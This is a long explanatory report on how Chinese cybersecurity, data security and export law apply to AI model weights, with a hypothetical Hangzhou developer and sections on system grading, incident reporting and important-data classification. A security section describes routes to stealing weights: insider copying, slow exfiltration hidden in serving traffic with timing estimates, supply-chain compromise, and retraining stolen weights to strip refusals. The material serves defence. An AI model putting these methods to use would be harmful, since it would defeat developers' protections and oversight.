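# How Chinese cybersecurity, data security and state secrets law applies to AI model weights

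## Model weights and the Chinese laws that may apply to them

Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how an AI model turns an input into an output. Developers store them as files, and anyone who has the files and enough computing power can run the model. China has no statute devoted to weights, so a Chinese developer has to look for its duties in the laws on cybersecurity, data security, state secrets and technology exports, and in newer rules written for AI services.

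Chinese companies have released the weights of many of their models for anyone to download. DeepSeek released those of a capable reasoning model in January 2025, and Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot have released weights too. Webster (2026) argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing was embracing open models while placing equal emphasis on security and control, and had not yet decided how to balance these aims.

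### Weights, checkpoints and copies

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers, combines those numbers with its weights in successive layers, and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. During training, a program runs the model on text, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. After enough repetitions, the weights contain what the model has learned about subjects such as grammar, chemistry and programming, in a form that engineers can only partly interpret.

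Engineers also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals in case a machine fails or a later part of training goes wrong. A long run leaves many checkpoints, and a late one may be nearly as capable as the finished model, so a company that protects only the final file leaves these other copies exposed.

A hypothetical company in Hangzhou holds an unreleased model that it trained on 40 trillion tokens. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters (here, another word for weights), of which 60 billion, or 2.5 percent, are active per token. It is a mixture of experts, which means that many of its layers contain a large number of parallel sub-networks, the "experts", and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. Running it therefore takes far less computation than running a model of the same size that uses all its parameters for every token. All 2.4 trillion parameters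 normally stay in memory, because the next token may need different experts. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so the company's training run took about 6 × 60 billion × 40 trillion operations, or 1.4 × 10²⁵.

At two bytes per parameter, the trained weights take up 4.8 terabytes, which fits on one hard disk and can be sent over a ten-gigabit connection in a little over an hour. Anyone who takes the files avoids the research, data collection and training, and pays only for the hardware to run the model. Webster noted that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars in hardware to operate at full capacity.

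Someone who uses a stolen password to get into a company's paid AI service for an afternoon can ask questions and keep the answers, but the company can log the questions, refuse some of them and close the account. A copy of the weights would let the same person run the model in private for as long as they like, retrain it to remove its refusals, study its internals and pass it on, and the company cannot get the files back. Prolonged access to the service is an intermediate case, since a rival can train its own model on millions of answers. The draft export catalogue of October 2026 makes a similar distinction, as it would control transfers of technology but leave some digital services outside the large-model controls (EconoTimes, *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access*, 2026).

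A model is closed-weight if the developer keeps the weight files private and sells access to the model, and open-weight if anyone may download the files. An open-weight model is not necessarily fully open source, because the developer may still withhold the training data and code.

Weights can leave the Hangzhou company in four ways, which raise different legal questions. In a theft, an outsider or a dishonest employee copies the files without the company's permission. Article 29 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids stealing network data. But Article 23 requires the company to prevent leaks and thefts, so the company may have broken the law too. Both articles appear in English in *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In an accidental leak,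 such as when someone leaves a storage folder open to the internet, the legal questions are only about the company's own precautions.

In a licensed transfer, the company deliberately provides the weights to a known recipient under a contract, so the main legal question is whether it needed anyone's permission. An open release is also deliberate, but the company does not know who the recipients are and cannot undo the release.

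### Which rules bind

The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) sets out the ranks of Chinese rules. The examples below all relate to AI.

| Rank | Who issues it | Example | Does it bind? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law; Data Security Law | Yes |
| Administrative regulation | The State Council, China's cabinet | Regulation on Network Data Security Management | Yes, below statutes |
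| Departmental rule, often titled "measures" | Ministries and similar bodies | Provisional measures on generative AI services, 2023 | Yes, below statutes and regulations |
| Recommended national standard | The standardisation authorities | GB/T 43697-2024, on classifying data | Not by itself |
| Draft for comment | Any of the above | Draft export catalogue, October 2026 | No |

Lawyers describe China's cybersecurity and data rules as "three laws plus two regulations". Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), whose China chapter is by the law firm Fangda Partners, counts the Personal Information Protection Law as one of the three laws, along with the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law. The two State Council regulations cover network data and critical information infrastructure, meaning systems that the state designates as vital.

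Under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, a ministry's departmental rules must implement an existing statute or State Council regulation, decision or order. Without such a basis, a ministry may not add to the obligations of citizens or companies, so it could not require developers to secure their weights. Where a subject falls to two or more departments, Article 92 requires either a State Council regulation or a joint rule. Rules from different departments have equal authority, and if two of them conflict on the same matter, the State Council decides which applies.

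Ministries also issue notices and announcements, which do not always go through the procedure for a departmental rule, which requires a decision at a ministerial meeting and an order signed by the minister. For these documents, it helps to check which higher-ranking law or regulation the ministry cites. A single announcement can also contain both binding and non-binding provisions. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48, contains a draft catalogue that is not yet binding and a registration duty that took effect on the day of publication. It cites the Foreign Trade Law and the State Council's regulations on technology trade as its basis.

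Outsiders can easily misjudge how binding Chinese standards are. The *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2017)* (2017) divides national standards into mandatory ones, which companies have to follow, and recommended ones, marked "GB/T", which the state only encourages them to follow. Fangda's lawyers describe recommended standards as generally not mandatory but a good reference point for compliance. Cory (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, gives them more force. He says that the standards committee TC260 turns the internet regulator's policy into "binding and quasi-binding" requirements, and that sectoral regulators must build their data catalogues on GB/T 43697-2024. The two accounts are compatible, because ignoring a recommended standard does not by itself break the law, but an official may still use the standard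 to judge whether a company met a vaguer statutory duty.

### Who is in charge of what

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) coordinates both cybersecurity and network data security, and it writes many of the rules on AI services. Cory described it as one body with two nameplates, formally listed under the Communist Party's Central Committee while also enforcing state law. This once made its power to issue rules hard to explain, because the original Legislation Law let only two categories of State Council agency issue binding departmental rules, according to NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023). The 2023 amendment added "bodies prescribed by law", a phrase that seems wide enough to include the CAC.

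Accounts differ on how strictly the CAC enforces its rules. Fangda's lawyers call its usual approach "soft", with informal inquiries, private talks and orders to correct problems. Cory saw tougher enforcement in September 2025, when the CAC penalised Dior for sending personal information to its French parent without approval.

The cyber police of the Ministry of Public Security and its local bureaus inspect companies and can detain suspects. The ministry also runs the Multi-Level Protection Scheme (MLPS), China's compulsory system for grading computer systems. The state security organs, which deal with espionage and related threats, supervise data security within their own field. Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical support and assistance to the police and the state security organs when these agencies lawfully protect national security or investigate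 crimes. The article does not specify what that assistance includes, and nothing in its wording excludes model weights.

The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) is responsible for exports and keeps the catalogue of prohibited and restricted technologies with the Ministry of Science and Technology. The planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, oversees the National Data Bureau, which works more to promote the use and trading of data than to restrict it. The agency and MOFCOM also jointly issued the measures for reviewing foreign investments that may affect national security. The law firm HSF Kramer lists information technology and key technologies among the sectors those reviews cover. The Hangzhou company could therefore have to deal with the planning agency if a foreign buyer sought control of the business, even if no files were transferred.

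A separate regulator, the National Administration of State Secrets Protection, oversees state secrets. The *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) lists science and technology among the areas in which state secrets can arise, and also covers other matters that the administration determines to be secret. In China Daily's *Revision of Law on Guarding State Secrets*, an official of the administration called the 2024 revision a necessary response to new problems and challenges.

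### Applying older statutes to weights

None of the older statutes mentions model weights, so any duty has to come from interpretation. The Cybersecurity Law does not mention them either, even after a 2025 amendment added Article 20, which covers AI. Article 20 commits the state to supporting algorithm research, training data and computing power, and to strengthening risk monitoring and security supervision. It places no specific duty on anyone who holds a model.

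The case for treating weights as data is strong. Article 3 of the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) defines data as "any record of information in electronic or any other form". The Cybersecurity Law uses the term "network data", which covers electronic data that people store, process or generate through networks, and it defines a network broadly enough to include any system of computers that stores and processes information. A training cluster fits that definition, so the files it writes are network data. Even if a single weight records nothing in particular, the weights together carry enough information that models can sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word. Whether weights belong to one of the stricter classes, such as important data, is much more doubtful, because those classes depend on how much harm a leak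 or misuse could do.

Where the wording of Chinese rules is ambiguous, how they apply to weights depends largely on how one interprets their purpose. On the asset reading, the rules protect weights because they are valuable to the state and to companies. The worry is typically loss to a competitor or a rival state, which Chinese analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) described as "the outflow of core technologies". On the hazard reading, the rules control weights because a recipient could use the model's capabilities to do harm, for instance through the cyberattacks that Webster mentions among the possible uses of downloaded weights.

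The Hangzhou company needs to make five checks to find out which duties it has. Several duties can apply at once, because the same 4.8 terabytes can be stored on a graded system, count as important data and match an entry in the export catalogue.

1. **Systems.** What MLPS level do the computers that hold the weights and checkpoints have, and has the state designated any of them as critical information infrastructure?
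2. **Data.** Do the weights themselves, or the training data behind them, fall into a class that carries extra duties?
3. **Secrecy.** Has an authorised body classified the weights, or anything that went into them, as a state secret? If not, the company may still want to protect them as a trade secret.
4. **Export.** Does the model match an entry in the current or the draft catalogue, and would the planned transaction count as an export? A licence to a foreign customer and a sale of the company itself both need this check.
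5. **AI-specific rules.** Which duties come from the measures on generative AI and similar services, and do they apply at all while the model remains unreleased?

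## Grading and protecting the systems that hold weights

The Cybersecurity Law applies to anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one, whatever files the network holds. The Hangzhou company therefore became a "network operator" when it switched on its training cluster, long before it had a product to sell. Some of the company's duties come directly from the law, and the rest depend on the MLPS level of each system that stores the weights.

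### What the Cybersecurity Law requires

Article 23 requires an operator to protect its network from interference, damage and unauthorised access, and to prevent leaks, theft and tampering. In CSET's translation, the operator must have internal security rules, a named person in charge, defences against viruses and intrusions, and monitoring, with logs kept for at least six months. It must also take measures such as sorting data into categories, backing up important data and using encryption. Article 27 also requires it to have an emergency plan and report incidents.

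Weights need protection from tampering as well as theft. An intruder who changes some of the numbers could make the model misbehave on particular inputs without changing the size of the files or making the model fail its usual tests. A company can detect the change by comparing each file's cryptographic hash, a short value calculated from its contents, with one it recorded earlier.

The current text of the law dates from an amendment of October 2025. According to Library of Congress' *China* (2026), the law had not changed before then since it took effect in 2017. Article 20, the new article on AI, also commits the state to supporting the use of AI in cyber defence. The amendment raised the article numbers of the main security provisions by two, so older commentary cites the current Article 23 as Article 21 and the current Article 27 as Article 25. In CSET's translation, Article 36 of the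 current law still refers to Article 21, which is now about public education campaigns.

The amendment also raised the fines. A company that neglects its duties under Articles 23 and 27 faces an order to correct the problem, a warning and possibly a fine of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan. If it refuses to comply, or if harm results, the fine is 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. The fine is 500,000 to 2 million yuan for severe consequences, such as a large-scale data leak, and 2 million to 10 million yuan for exceptionally severe ones. The people directly responsible can also be fined up to 1 million yuan. In *迈入“智能时代”新阶段 看网络安全法的变与不变*, a commentary on the amendment, Fang highlights that the maximum for operators of critical information infrastructure rose from 1 million to 10 million yuan. As worded, Article 61 applies the two highest bands to ordinary operators too.

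These fines are small compared with the value of the files. If each chip in the Hangzhou cluster performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs two dollars an hour, the company's training run took about 9.7 million chip-hours and cost about $19 million. The maximum fine is about $1.5 million. The company's commercial interest in keeping the weights therefore gives it a much stronger incentive to protect them than the fine does.

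### Defining and grading the system

The MLPS follows a fixed order. The operator defines the system, proposes a level, submits it for review, files it with the police, builds the controls for that level and has an outside tester check them. GB/T 22240-2020, the national standard for the first two steps, covers only systems that do not involve state secrets.

Operators can grade information systems, network facilities and "data resources". Code of China's *Information security technology-Classification guide for classified protection of cybersecurity* (2020), an English version of the standard, defines data resources as a collection of data that has, or should come to have, value. Weights easily fit that definition. The National Radio and Television Administration's *Classification guide for classified protection of broadcasting cybersecurity* (2020), which is based on the same standard,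 recommends that broadcasters grade large datasets together with their platform if one organisation is responsible for both.

The Hangzhou company could grade its training cluster and weight storage as one system or separately. Separate grading makes sense if far fewer people need access to the storage than to the cluster. But the cluster writes checkpoints and loads the full weights into memory, so a low grade for the cluster would give a thief an easier way to steal the same weights.

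The level depends on who would suffer if someone damaged the system or leaked its data, and how badly. The broadcasting guide sets out the full grid:

| Who or what suffers | Ordinary harm | Serious harm | Particularly serious harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citizens, companies and other organisations | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| Social order and the public interest | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
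| National security | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |

The operator applies the grid twice, once to information security and once to service continuity, and the system takes the higher of the two levels. If the Hangzhou cluster broke down, training would stop and the company would lose money, which suggests level 1 or 2, but a theft of the weights is harder to grade.

Level 2 is right if theft of the weights would harm only the company. The company might lose its lead over competitors, or even its business, but harm to a company's own interests never leads above level 2 in the grid, however much the weights cost to produce.

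Level 3 requires serious harm to the public, or at least ordinary harm to national security. A model that could help its holder break into hospital or company networks might meet the public harm condition. It could meet the national security condition for the same reason, or because a rival state would gain a technology that China wanted to keep. The broadcasting guide counts effects on the "socialist market economic order" as a national security matter, so the loss of an economically important technology might also qualify. Weights can therefore lead to a level 3 grade whether they are treated as a valuable asset or as a hazard.

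For level 4, the company would need reason to expect serious harm to national security or particularly serious harm to the public. Test results showing that the model could disable power grids would be such a reason, and a version trained for the defence industry might be another. The class of data a network holds can also raise its level. A 2025 energy-sector rule, in the version from GMT8 Press, requires level 3 or above for networks that hold the sector's important data, and level 4 or the extra protection for critical infrastructure for those that hold its core data. The rule shows how a regulator can link data classes to protection levels, though it does not bind AI companies outside the energy sector.

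On the facts so far, level 3 is the best-supported grade for both the cluster and the storage. This grade is still a judgement, because the broadcasting guide's degrees of harm suit outages better than copying. They refer to how far an organisation can still do its work, as well as financial loss, legal problems and effects on society. If weights are stolen, the company can carry on as before, and the harm depends on what the thief does with the model.

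If the company intended to publish the weights in a month, a leak would mainly bring forward their release, so secrecy would be a weak reason for level 3. Tampering would still be serious, because the public would download the altered files.

Under the broadcasting guide, a customer that rents computers from a public cloud provider must still grade the systems it runs there, while the provider grades the platform. The platform's level should in principle be no lower than that of the systems it carries, so a level 3 system that stores weights should run on a platform of at least level 3.

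### Review, filing and testing

An operator can assign level 1 on its own. For level 2 and above, it has to ask cybersecurity and business experts to review the proposed grade, get approval from the sector's regulator and file the result with the police. If the police reject the filing, the operator has to grade the system again. It also has to revisit the grade when a change in the system's data or services could affect the potential harm. For the Hangzhou company, a new model with much stronger hacking abilities would be such a change, even on the same computers.

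The Ministry of Public Security tightened the procedure in two notices issued in March and April 2025. Operators of systems at level 2 and above had to update their filings by 30 November 2025 and complete a survey of their data and its cross-border flows, according to Fangda's lawyers writing in Chambers. A company could reasonably declare its weights as a data asset in this survey. Operators at level 3 and above must also send the police and their sector's regulator an annual plan that describes their assets, the problems they are fixing and their future security work.

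An accredited organisation must test a level 3 system at least once a year. Testers use GB/T 28448-2019, the Standardization Administration of China's *Evaluation requirement for classified protection of cybersecurity* (2019). Accounts of the 2025 marking scheme differ slightly. Fangda's lawyers report that a system needs a score above 90 percent and no major risks to count as compliant. NSFOCUS's *网络安全 2026* (2026) reports that three verdicts (compliant, basically compliant and non-compliant) replaced the percentage score. These accounts can both be right if testers still calculate a score to reach the verdict. The new report template emphasises major risks more, so a company can no longer make up for an exposed store of model weights with good marks elsewhere.

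Police inspections are separate from this annual test. MLex's *China expands police cybersecurity inspections of data, algorithms under new rules* (2026) reported in August that the Ministry of Public Security had replaced its 2018 inspection rules with ones that cover data processing and algorithms more explicitly. The ministry's consultation draft, *公安机关网络空间安全监督检查办法（征求意见稿）*, let police scan networks online for weaknesses. It also let police forces at city level or above carry out penetration tests (simulated break-ins) on systems outside critical infrastructure if they first told the operator when and what they would test.

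Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026) reports that the draft cybercrime law would require either provincial-level approval or the operator's authorisation for penetration tests of networks at level 3 or higher. The Hangzhou company could authorise tests of its own cluster, but an outside researcher would need one of these permissions before trying to break in.

Passing the MLPS test does not fulfill all of the company's data duties. Geopolitechs' *China's Final Data Security Risk Assessment Rules* stresses that the risk assessments required under the 2026 data rules are separate from the test.

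### Level 3 controls around a weights file

GB/T 22239-2019 contains the controls for levels 1 to 4. It omits level 5, for which the state sets special requirements (Standards of China, 2019, English version). Open Security Architecture's *GB/T 22239-2019 Multi-Level Protection Scheme 2.0 (Level 3)* divides the level 3 controls into ten areas, from the physical site and network boundaries to staff and daily operations. None of the controls is specific to AI models, but several would protect a weights file.

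At level 3, users must prove their identity in at least two ways, one of them cryptographic, so a stolen password alone should not open the weight store. The system must control access by individual user or program and by individual file or database table. The Hangzhou company could let its training program write checkpoints, let three named engineers read them and refuse everyone else. The network boundary should block connections by default, and the company must be able to detect or restrict unauthorized connections that staff make from internal machines to outside networks.

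The standard also requires encryption for important business data in transit and in storage. Where laws or state rules require a system to use commercial cryptography (the kind for information that is not a state secret), the State Cryptography Administration's *商用密码应用安全性评估管理办法* (2023) requires the operator to plan and fund it and have it assessed regularly. Encryption makes the files on a stolen disk unreadable, provided that the keys are stored elsewhere. But the chips normally need decrypted weights to run the model, so an intruder who controls a running machine may be able to copy them from memory. Confidential computing, which keeps data in a protected area of the hardware during use, reduces this risk, but level 3 does not require it.

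Logs must cover every user and record important actions and security events, and the company must protect them from deletion. Level 3 also divides administration among system administrators, who run the machines, security administrators, who set the protection policy, and audit administrators, who examine the records. The company needs a full-time security administrator who holds no other post. Separating these roles should prevent an engineer who gives a friend access to the weights from erasing the evidence.

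Many companies keep checkpoints in cloud object storage, a service that holds large files and makes them available over a network. In December 2025 the standards committee TC260 published a practice guide, *网络安全标准实践指南* (2025), that gives security requirements for databases and object storage connected to public networks. The guide warns that weaknesses there can lead to leaks that threaten national security. It is not binding by itself, but it gives companies a more recent reference than the 2019 standard.

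### When a laboratory or its cloud provider becomes critical infrastructure

The regulator responsible for a sector, not the operator, decides which systems are critical information infrastructure, as Fangda's lawyers explain in Chambers. The State Council's regulation requires regulators to consider how important a system is to the sector's core business, how much harm its failure or a data leak could do, and how much either would affect other sectors.

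A laboratory that only trains models is a weak candidate for designation as critical infrastructure, because few others depend on its cluster. The case is stronger if banks, hospitals and ministries rely on its service. Its cloud provider may qualify sooner, since the failure of one large platform can disrupt many customers at once. Designating the provider's platform would not by itself make the Hangzhou company an operator of critical infrastructure, but the provider might add stricter terms to its customer contracts.

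Article 33 of the Cybersecurity Law also counts the harm from a data leak, so a regulator could in principle designate a weight store as critical infrastructure even if an outage would not disrupt anyone. The 2025 police notices make level 5 an important factor in designation, but NSFOCUS points out that they do not equate level 5 with critical infrastructure. A level 5 system is therefore not designated automatically, and a level 3 cluster can still be designated.

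Designation adds to the operator's ordinary duties. The operator must set up a dedicated security body, run background checks on that body's head and on staff in critical posts, train and assess employees, and hold regular emergency drills. It needs security and confidentiality agreements with suppliers of network products and services, and a national security review before it buys products that may affect national security. It must also assess its networks every year and report the results to its regulator.

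The background checks and supplier agreements address real routes to the weights. The duty to keep disaster-recovery backups of important systems and databases, however, could make the weights harder to keep secret. If the company includes its weights in these backups, it creates another complete copy that needs the same protection as the original.

### Reporting a theft

China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025. In DLA Piper's (2025) summary, an incident is an event that harms networks, information systems or the data and applications in them, and negatively affects the nation, society or the economy. Huanqiu's *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* (2025), an interview with a CAC official, confirms that the rules cover all operators who build or run networks in China or provide services through them.

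Stealing model weights by copying them would probably count as an incident even though the original file is unharmed, because CMS's *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) gives hackers stealing and releasing customer information as a typical example. It is less clear whether the theft would be serious enough to report. The rules have four grades, and only incidents in the upper three, starting with "relatively severe", must be reported.

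The most familiar reporting threshold is the number of people affected, which starts at one million, but a theft of weights may affect no identifiable person. According to Fangda's lawyers, a leak of important or core data must be reported whatever its size. If the weights are neither, the company would have to look at the criteria for economic loss and for other serious threats to national security or the public. It is hard to express the value of a stolen copy as a direct loss, since the company still has the original. Because the deadline is short, it is safer to report the theft of an entire unreleased model without waiting to settle this point.

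The Hangzhou company would have four hours from discovery to report to the local CAC office. An operator of critical infrastructure has one hour, and reports to its sector's regulator and the police. The first report describes the affected systems, the incident, the harm so far and the response. The company can add its analysis of the causes, further risks and leads for investigators within 72 hours of that report. It has to submit a final summary within 30 days of finishing its response. Because the theft would be a suspected crime, the company also has to inform the police promptly, whether or not it operates critical infrastructure.

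These deadlines run from detection. If a thief copies the weights in March and the company discovers the theft in September, the four-hour deadline starts in September. By then, the six-month minimum period for keeping logs from March may have expired.

### Attacks that remain after compliance

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposes five security levels specifically for weights. Each level specifies the attackers that a laboratory should be able to stop. GB/T 22239 also describes the attackers that each MLPS level should withstand, so the two schemes correspond fairly well as written.

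| MLPS level | Attacker in GB/T 22239 | Closest RAND level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | An individual with very few resources | SL1: amateurs |
| 2 | A small group with few resources | SL2: professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | An organised group with considerable resources | SL3: crime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | A state-level hostile organisation | SL4: routine operations by leading cyber powers |
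| 5 | Not described | SL5: top-priority operations by the strongest cyber powers |

MLPS and RAND's scheme match less closely in their controls. RAND's report recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and hardening the programs through which the model gives answers. MLPS level 3 gives a company the tools to do these things, but a tester can pass the system without asking how many checkpoints exist. RAND's scheme is now over two years old, and later work has mostly extended it rather than replaced it. In particular, the SL5 Task Force has been developing detailed requirements for the highest level.

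Compliance would still prevent many ordinary thefts. NSFOCUS counted about 10 million internet-facing assets in China with high-risk ports (numbered entry points for network traffic) open. About 390,000 of them (3.9 percent) had port 2375 open. Administrators use this port to control software containers remotely, and an intruder can use it to take over the machine if it is left unprotected. Blocking traffic by default, two-step login and an annual test should catch that kind of mistake.

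Insiders are harder to stop because engineers who debug a training run may need to read its checkpoints, and neither two-step login nor file permissions will stop someone who is allowed to open the file. Logs may reveal afterwards that someone copied a checkpoint. Level 4 adds a requirement that several people jointly manage critical posts, but this helps only if the company counts posts with access to weights as critical. A stronger control would require two people to approve every export of a checkpoint, with neither able to bypass the other.

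An intruder inside a serving system, the computers that run the model for users, can copy the weights slowly and hide them among ordinary answers. At five megabits a second, one two-thousandth of the capacity of a ten-gigabit connection, copying the full 4.8 terabytes would take 89 days. Compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter first would shorten this to 22 days but somewhat reduce the model's quality. A busy service may normally send more than five megabits of text a second, so an alarm for unusually large transfers might never go off.

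RAND's report recommends physically limiting how much data can leave the network that holds the weights. The Hangzhou company could do this easily while only a few of its own researchers use the model, since the model's answers to them need little bandwidth. After a public launch, a limit low enough to delay a thief for years could also prevent the company from serving its customers. MLPS level 3 requires control of traffic at the network boundary but sets no such limit.

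Supply-chain attacks can bypass access controls by placing hostile code in software the company trusts. NSFOCUS describes how the North Korean group Lazarus stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. The group took over the device of a developer at Bybit's wallet supplier and added malicious code to a routine update. Bybit's staff saw a normal transfer on their screens but unknowingly approved a different one to the attackers, so requiring several signatures did not prevent the theft. A hostile update to a training program could similarly copy weights using the program's own permissions. Level 3 includes checks on suppliers and outsourced software, but a model's software can depend on thousands of outside components, and an annual test cannot examine every update to them.

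Foreign intelligence services can combine all these methods. NSFOCUS reports that a group it calls ChainedShark has targeted specialists at Chinese universities and research institutes since May 2024, using fluent Chinese and convincing conference invitations to deliver its malware. A level 3 laboratory is not built to withstand such an attacker for long. A level 4 laboratory nominally is, but level 4 relies on general controls from 2019 that do not require a bandwidth limit or protection for weights while the model runs.

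## Deciding whether weights are important or core data

Chinese data law classifies data as general, important or core. Weights count as general data unless their leak or misuse would do enough harm to put them in a higher class. In practice, a regulator usually has to confirm the higher class before the strictest duties apply. The Hangzhou company therefore has to judge how a regulator would classify its model and find out whether any regulator has already classified it.

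### Whether weights record information

Weights very probably meet the Data Security Law's broad definition of data, even though nobody recorded the numbers to preserve a fact. The definition in DigiChina's *Translation* (2021) does not require a record to be intentional or readable unaided. A compressed sound file, for example, also needs software to decode it.

The law regulates "data handling", which includes storing, using, transmitting, providing and disclosing data. Saving a checkpoint counts as storing data, licensing a model as providing it, and an open release as disclosing it. Article 27 therefore requires the company to run a data security system that covers the whole workflow, train its staff and take technical measures, on the basis of the MLPS. Under Article 29 it must also monitor risks and act immediately on a leak. These duties apply to general data too, and a company that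 neglects them can be fined 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, or up to 2 million yuan after a large-scale leak.

### The harm test

Article 21 of the Data Security Law grades data by its importance to economic and social development and by the danger if someone alters, destroys, leaks or misuses it. The law does not define important data, but Article 62 of the State Council's Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since 1 January 2025, does. In Sabio's English version, *Regulation on Network Data Security Management*, important data is data that belongs to a specific field, group or region, or reaches a certain precision and scale, and whose leak or misuse "may directly endanger" national security, the economy, social stability or public health and safety.

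The company could use the word "directly" to argue that its weights are not important data, but the argument is weak. Stolen weights cause harm only if someone runs the model and decides to misuse it, but much of the data that the authorities plainly regard as important, such as the floor plans of a guarded site, also causes harm only if someone misuses it.

GB/T 43697-2024, the recommended standard on classifying data, presents the definition as a grid. Under the standard, data that affects only the organisation itself or individual citizens is generally not important data.

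| What the leak or misuse would harm | Particularly serious harm | Serious harm | Ordinary harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National security | Core | Core | Important |
| Economic operation | Core | Important | General |
| Social order | Core | Important | General |
| Public interest | Core | Important | General |
| Rights of organisations or individuals | General | General | General |

This grid closely matches the one for MLPS levels. Harm that puts a system at level 3 generally makes the data important, and harm that puts it at level 4 or 5 makes the data core. If a company tells the police that its weight store is at level 3 because a theft could harm national security, it will find it hard to argue to the data regulator that the weights are general data. Ordinary economic harm is an exception. It can justify level 3 under the broadcasting guide but leaves the weights as general data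 in this grid.

Appendix G of the standard lists 18 factors for identifying important data. As TC260 drafted it, data must first meet the standard's general conditions for important data, most of which concern harm, and the factors then help identify it. Some factors fit the asset reading. Factor f covers data that concerns China's scientific and technological strength, affects its international competitiveness or relates to export-controlled items, and factor o includes the trade secrets of key companies. Others fit the hazard reading. Factor h covers undisclosed methods of cyberattack and information that assists attacks, and factor n includes data that someone could use to make biological weapons. Factor q mentions the security of AI itself without explaining what that means.

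Several of these factors apply only to undisclosed information. Once a company has published its weights, another person obtaining a copy does little further harm, so the case for classifying the weights as important data is much stronger before release than after.

Core data is a smaller class. Article 21 describes it as data related to national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. The standard narrows this broad description by requiring serious harm to national security, particularly serious harm to one of the other public interests, a direct effect on political security, or a decision by the relevant authorities. A general-purpose model from a private company would rarely qualify without test results that would also justify MLPS level 4.

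### How data gets the label

Article 21 of the Data Security Law requires each region and department to draw up a catalogue of important data. Under Article 29 of the regulations, companies must identify and declare their important data. If the authorities confirm that the data is important, they must promptly notify the company or announce the classification publicly.

According to China Briefing's *Cross-Border Data Transfers Official Q&A (II)* (2025), the CAC said in May 2025 that a company commits no violation and faces no penalty for failing to identify important data if its sector has no identification standard and the authorities have not told it to declare its data. Loeb & Loeb's *China's CAC Answers Questions on Cross-Border Data Transfer in April and May* (2025) calls this a "safe harbor".

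An AI developer cannot be sure that it meets the first condition. The CAC named industry, telecommunications, natural resources and statistics as areas that already had guidance. According to Conventus Law's *An Overview Of The Developments In China’s Data Security And Important Data*, the industrial guidelines, YD/T 4981-2024, cover 20 sectors, including software and IT services. If the Hangzhou company counts as a software company, its sector has a standard, and it should be able to show that it applied the standard to its weights.

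Appendix G probably does not remove the protection either, although it is a public standard that applies to every sector. *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (Gong, Luo and Dong, 2025) reports that the CAC said in April 2025 that companies can use the appendix to identify important data. But the CAC's assurance in May 2025 most likely referred to standards for a particular sector. Appendix G had been in force since October 2024, so if a general standard were enough to remove the protection, the assurance would have protected nobody.

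The rule on transfers abroad is clearer. Under Article 37 of the regulations, a company does not need a security assessment for data that it has declared as important but that no authority has confirmed as important through a notice or public announcement. This applies whether or not a sector standard exists. The rule also has the force of a State Council regulation, whereas the assurance about penalties comes from official answers by the CAC. Those answers may carry less weight with the police and the telecommunications authorities, which can also impose fines under the regulations.

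### Whether any published list names weights

China's free trade zones may publish "negative lists" of data that needs an assessment or another procedure before it leaves the country. Geopolitechs (2024) explains that companies in a zone can export data that is not on the list without those procedures, although companies in Beijing still have to complete a filing to confirm that the data is not listed.

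Beijing's list is the most relevant to AI. The city issued the current edition on 11 May 2026 and extended it from the free trade zone to the whole municipality (Beijing Municipal Government, *Cross-Border Data Transfer Negative List Measures Benefit Businesses Across Beijing*, 2026). The list itself is Beijing Municipal Government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025版）*.

Its section on AI training data treats data as important if a company collects or produces it in research and design, and if it is high-value, sensitive and related to the industry's competitiveness. The examples include algorithm source code, control programs, test data and *jichu moxing shuju* (基础模型数据). The last term can mean "foundation-model data" or "basic model data", and either way it is unclear whether it covers the weights or only the data used to build a model.

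The other examples favour including weights, because a developer produces its source code and control programs, and weights are a more valuable product of the same work. But the notes to the section limit it to exports of training data in the form of text, speech or images, and define training data as important data and personal information within the input samples used to train a model. Weights are an output of training, so on this definition they fall outside the section. The developer's own control programs would normally fall outside it too, which suggests that the drafters did not carefully reconcile the entry with the notes.

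The section on self-driving cars is more explicit. It lists "algorithm parameters" (算法参数), along with algorithm files, source code and training data, if they affect national technological strength, international competitiveness, the security of geographic information or production safety. For a driving system based on a neural network, algorithm parameters would naturally include the weights. The entry applies only to companies in the self-driving industry, but it shows that a Chinese authority is willing to call model parameters important data. It also weakens the broad reading of the AI section, because the drafters had a clear term for parameters and did not use it there.

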